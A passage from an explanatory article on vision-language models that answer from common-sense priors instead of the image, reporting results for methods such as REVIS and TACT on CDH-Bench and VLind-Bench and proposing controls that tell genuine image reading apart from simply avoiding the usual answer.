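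Reversing the order of the two claims in a yes/no question exposed the same weakness. On questions where LLaVA had no consistent prior for the ordinary answer, the method raised accuracy on contradicting images by 41.5 points in the original order but lowered it by 14.6 points in the reverse order.

REVIS, an older method that Chen and colleagues included for comparison, shows a similar effect. It changed 43 of LLaVA's yes/no answers, all from "yes" to "no". Thirty-six of the changes were for contradicting images and seven for matching ones, so they did depend on the image. However, the gain didn't carry over to multiple choice.

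When the researchers fitted their own method on contradicting images alone, it corrected more errors on those images but substantially reduced accuracy on matching ones. Because of this trade-off, which also appears in the dog example, they fitted the method on both kinds of image.

### Training on text alone

Ling and colleagues changed the model itself, without using any pictures. Their method, TACT, published in August 2026, starts from ordinary facts, such as that strawberries are red. They ask the model about each fact in several wordings. If the model gives the usual answer at least 80% of the time, another language model supplies an unusual alternative, such as a pink strawberry. Otherwise, the fact stays as it is. They then turn the results into written scenes with questions.

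Qwen3-VL 8B, the model being trained, answers these questions, and the researchers discard the ones it gets right. For the rest, they collect reasoning that follows the written scene, either from further attempts by the same model or from a much larger one. They first train the model to imitate this reasoning, then to prefer it over its own reasoning that led to the usual answer. The training changes only the language part of the model.

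On the contradicting images in CDH-Bench, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.3% with multiple choice and from 53.7% to 68.0% with yes/no questions. On VLind-Bench it rose from 75.7% to 86.1%. Accuracy on matching images hardly changed, going from 94.2% to 94.0% on CDH-Bench and from 91.6% to 91.9% on VLind-Bench.

Every training item contradicted common sense, so the model could have just learned to choose odd answers. The stable scores on matching images are good evidence against that, and so are the multiple-choice results on CDH-Bench. Stereotyped answers fell by 12.3 points and correct answers rose by 12.6, while other errors stayed at about 8%. A model that avoided the usual option without using the image should have chosen the irrelevant options more often, unless it could tell from the text alone which alternative the test designers intended.

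The image encoder stayed the same, so the gains can't come from better encoding. They suggest the original model already received useful information about many of the disputed details but gave it too little weight. This is stronger evidence than the repeated-sampling result, which guessing could explain.

### Controls that would expose answering against the stereotype

The simplest control is the both-right score, which stayed at 40% when the imaginary model learned to avoid "four".

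Testing on properties left out of the training or fitting shows whether an improvement carries over. Chen and colleagues left out one category at a time. With counting left out, Qwen3-VL still gained 10.0 points on unusual counts in the multiple-choice format and lost nothing on ordinary ones. With attributes left out, it gained 10.7 points in the yes/no format on images that contradicted the usual answer but lost 9.3 on images that matched it, which is close to what would happen if the model just avoided the usual answer. Tests should also include exceptions in more than one direction, as with the three-legged dogs.

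Neutral items, such as rows of plain shapes, help show whether a model has become better at reading images or only relies less on its prior. A model that has become better at counting should also count the shapes more accurately, whereas a change only in the weight of its prior should leave its accuracy on them about the same.

The model also shouldn't be able to predict which images are unusual. Unusual images could make up 10% of the test in one run, 50% in another and 90% in a third, with the same wording and similar editing traces for unusual and ordinary images. If the model's answers follow the images, its accuracy on each kind should stay roughly constant. If the prompt includes worked examples, researchers would also need to vary the share of unusual images among them, since a model can use that share to adjust its guesses.

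Questions about what is usual would show whether an intervention has made the model follow the picture too much.
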